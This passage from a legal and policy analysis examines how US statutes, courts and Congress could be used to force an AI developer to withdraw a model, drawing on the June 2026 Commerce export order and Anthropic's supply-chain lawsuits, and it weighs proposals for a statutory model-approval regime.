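| Defense Production Act | Available; the exemption covers only how agencies write regulations | The company can argue that an order was arbitrary |
| IEEPA sanctions | Available against Treasury and Commerce | The judge may rely on classified evidence the company cannot see |
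| 2018 supply-chain law | Only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice | The company cannot start in a trial court |

The D.C. Circuit described the last of these limits in Anthropic's case. Under any of the laws in the table, a company cannot use the 1946 act to sue the president personally, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency. The company would instead sue the officials who carried out the order.

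The exemption for export controls is the most important one for AI. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on Commerce's export blacklist. It held that the company could not sue under the 1946 act and had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the export control statute.

That standard would have made Commerce's June order to Anthropic difficult to overturn. A judge might have agreed that using a model over the internet is probably not an export, but still found the law too unclear to call Commerce's reading a plain violation. The company's better argument would have been that Commerce skipped the interagency process that the statute spells out.

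### How far judges defer on security

Judges generally interpret statutes for themselves but defer more to officials' judgment of how dangerous something is. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's ban even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court partly compensated by hearing the full case six weeks later.

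Some of the government's supporters also accept that judges should review security decisions. Joel Thayer of AFPI disagreed with Judge Lin's ruling but accepted her point that the government cannot end judicial review simply by invoking "national security."

The government is usually more likely to win in court when Congress has specifically approved its action. Courts blocked Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against TikTok in 2020. Congress later passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the US market, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in January 2025.

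### Why companies comply first

A company that defies an order while challenging it in court risks punishment if it loses. Willfully breaking export or sanctions rules can bring up to 20 years in prison. Banks and cloud providers may also stop serving a company that openly disobeys the government, since they could face penalties themselves.

A company that obeys an order can still sue over it. Obeying can even help the lawsuit, because the company usually cannot recover lost sales from the government later, so a judge may treat those losses as irreparable. The Defense Production Act also protects a company that complies from claims by customers whose orders it delayed.

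The disadvantage is that the government has less reason to hurry. Commerce got what it wanted on the evening of June 12, while Anthropic kept losing sales throughout the negotiations. If officials then withdraw the order, the lawsuit normally ends without a ruling, as Legion's did.

### A crisis order, day by day

Suppose the president declares an emergency and, the same day, officials order a developer to withdraw a model. The court dates below come from Anthropic's two supply-chain cases, counted from Hegseth's announcement on February 27. The dates for Congress assume that a member introduces a resolution immediately, neither chamber changes the timetable, and the second chamber passes the first chamber's text unchanged.

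| Day | Courts | Congress |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | The company complies | A committee receives the resolution |
| 10 | The company sues | |
| 15 | | First committee's deadline |
| 18 | | First chamber's deadline to vote |
| 27 | A trial judge grants an injunction | |
| 33 | | Second committee's deadline |
| 34 | The injunction takes effect | |
| 36 | | Second chamber's deadline to vote |
| 40 | An appeals court refuses to suspend the other ban | |
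| About 48 | | The president's deadline to sign or veto |
| 81 | The appeals court hears arguments | |
| 181 | The trial judge issues a final ruling | |
| 210 | The appeals court rules | |

The injunction took effect after a week, which gave the government time to appeal, DW reported. Even after that, Anthropic had only partial relief. The law firm A&O Shearman warned military contractors that the second designation still applied to them.

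A company could move faster by asking a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, which the judge can issue within a day or two, sometimes before the government has replied. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A developer with its legal papers ready might have its model back online by day 3. But the judge would have to decide, with very little evidence, to restore a model that officials called dangerous, and few judges would want to do that while hospitals were offline.

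The June export order ended before any court had ruled on it. Legion sued on day 11, Commerce let some organizations use Mythos 5 again on day 14, and Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on day 18. A rated order for 60 days of computing would be more than half finished by day 34. Courts may therefore never rule on whether a short order is lawful, and a final judgment after six months may concern a model that the developer has already replaced.

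### The case for relying on old statutes

People who would rely on existing law argue first that Congress is too slow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares that complaint but concluded that lawmakers should start immediately. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, he wrote that AI could advance from its current abilities to "a country of geniuses" in the years Congress might take to act.

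The president can act quickly under old statutes because they are already in force, and could act just as quickly under a new one once Congress had passed it. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would make a company obey an order before it could appeal. But it is hard to pass such a law before it is needed. Mark and Scher note that the government created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and fear that it could be too late to act after a comparable AI disaster. That difficulty is a good reason to keep using old laws for now, but it doesn't show that they are good enough to rely on permanently.

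A second argument for old statutes is that they are broad. Officials can apply a phrase like "national defense" to a danger nobody foresaw, whereas a law written for today's dangers might miss the next one. Amodei partly agrees, writing that AI laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless duties and overlooked the most important risks. But he now thinks the dangers are clear enough to legislate.

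A broad statute helps a president only if it covers what the president wants to do. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) considered whether the president could force developers to submit models for review before release. It quickly rejected IEEPA and the Communications Act because using them this way would stretch them too far. It also found the Defense Production Act a poor fit, because the act's power to demand information exists mainly to find weaknesses in supply chains. Five weeks later, the Commerce Department acted under export law, which was not among the laws the paper had listed.

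Rozenshtein had doubts about treating remote use as an export, but he considered the June order at least legally plausible, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A power of doubtful legality can be enough to make a company cooperate for 18 days. Relying on such a power is riskier in a real emergency, because a determined developer might persuade a judge to lift the order when it is most needed.

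### The danger of arbitrary or political use

Critics of the June order also objected to how the government chose its target. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out that officials acted on a report from Amazon, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Because the government was already feuding with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it was worried about safety or punishing the company. Hegseth made punishment seem more likely by publicly celebrating the order.

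Officials in a crisis have to act on incomplete information, and a model can be dangerous even if the president dislikes its maker. Clear standards would also help an honest official show that any company with the same test results would have received the same order. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington intends to switch models on and off, Congress must provide meaningful standards and a defined process.

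Foreign governments also took notice. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warning that a country that depends on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight". Allies might accept an occasional shutdown more readily if they knew in advance what would cause one.

Opponents of licensing also fear political misuse, but they don't want Congress to create the power at all. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, points to China, where regulators turned a registry and safety reviews for AI services into a licensing system that also enforces political conformity. He argues that an American government able to delay a release could likewise ask for protection against cyberattacks at first and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Like Ball and Frazier, he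 prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department.

American courts would give developers protection that Chinese companies lack, which limits the comparison with China. Loesel's worry about leverage is still reasonable, but in June, a month after he wrote, the government showed that it could withdraw a model without any licensing law. If Congress refuses to pass a statute, the government would keep that power, with fewer limits than Congress might impose.

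Voluntary testing would help defenders prepare for a new model. Ball and Frazier suggest that developers give government testers access two or three weeks before release, so officials have time to warn hospitals and local governments and help them repair their systems. Because the testing is voluntary, it would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### What a law to block models would need

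Amodei models his proposal on aviation regulation. Qualified outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The law would limit this power to those four dangers and protect companies against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

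Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones. A high compute threshold would exempt most small developers, but the rules could still burden a new competitor trying to catch up.

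Mark and Scher think an approval system could survive in court if Congress clearly authorizes it, as the major questions doctrine requires. They advise Congress to define what right a developer has to release a model and when that right begins, because this affects how much notice and what kind of hearing the developer is due. They also worry that normal rulemaking is too slow for AI, so the law would need a quick way to update its thresholds.

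Free speech protections are another obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an approval requirement as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing rule that delays speech. The government can justify such a rule more easily than an outright ban on publishing research. The usual precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide by a short deadline, a judge to rule promptly, and the government, not the filmmaker, to carry the burden of proof. If courts applied those rules to AI, the government could not keep a model offline just because its developer had not proved it safe.

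Secret standards would make such a review difficult. Under Trump's June executive order, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models deserve special scrutiny, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. Congress could keep the most sensitive test questions secret but publish the level of danger that justifies blocking a model, and let a judge see the test results.

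The law would also have to provide for emergencies, because outside testing takes time. It could let officials withdraw a model immediately for seven days, then require them to present their evidence to a judge to keep it withdrawn longer. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its June 12 order in court by June 19, eleven days before it lifted the last of the controls.
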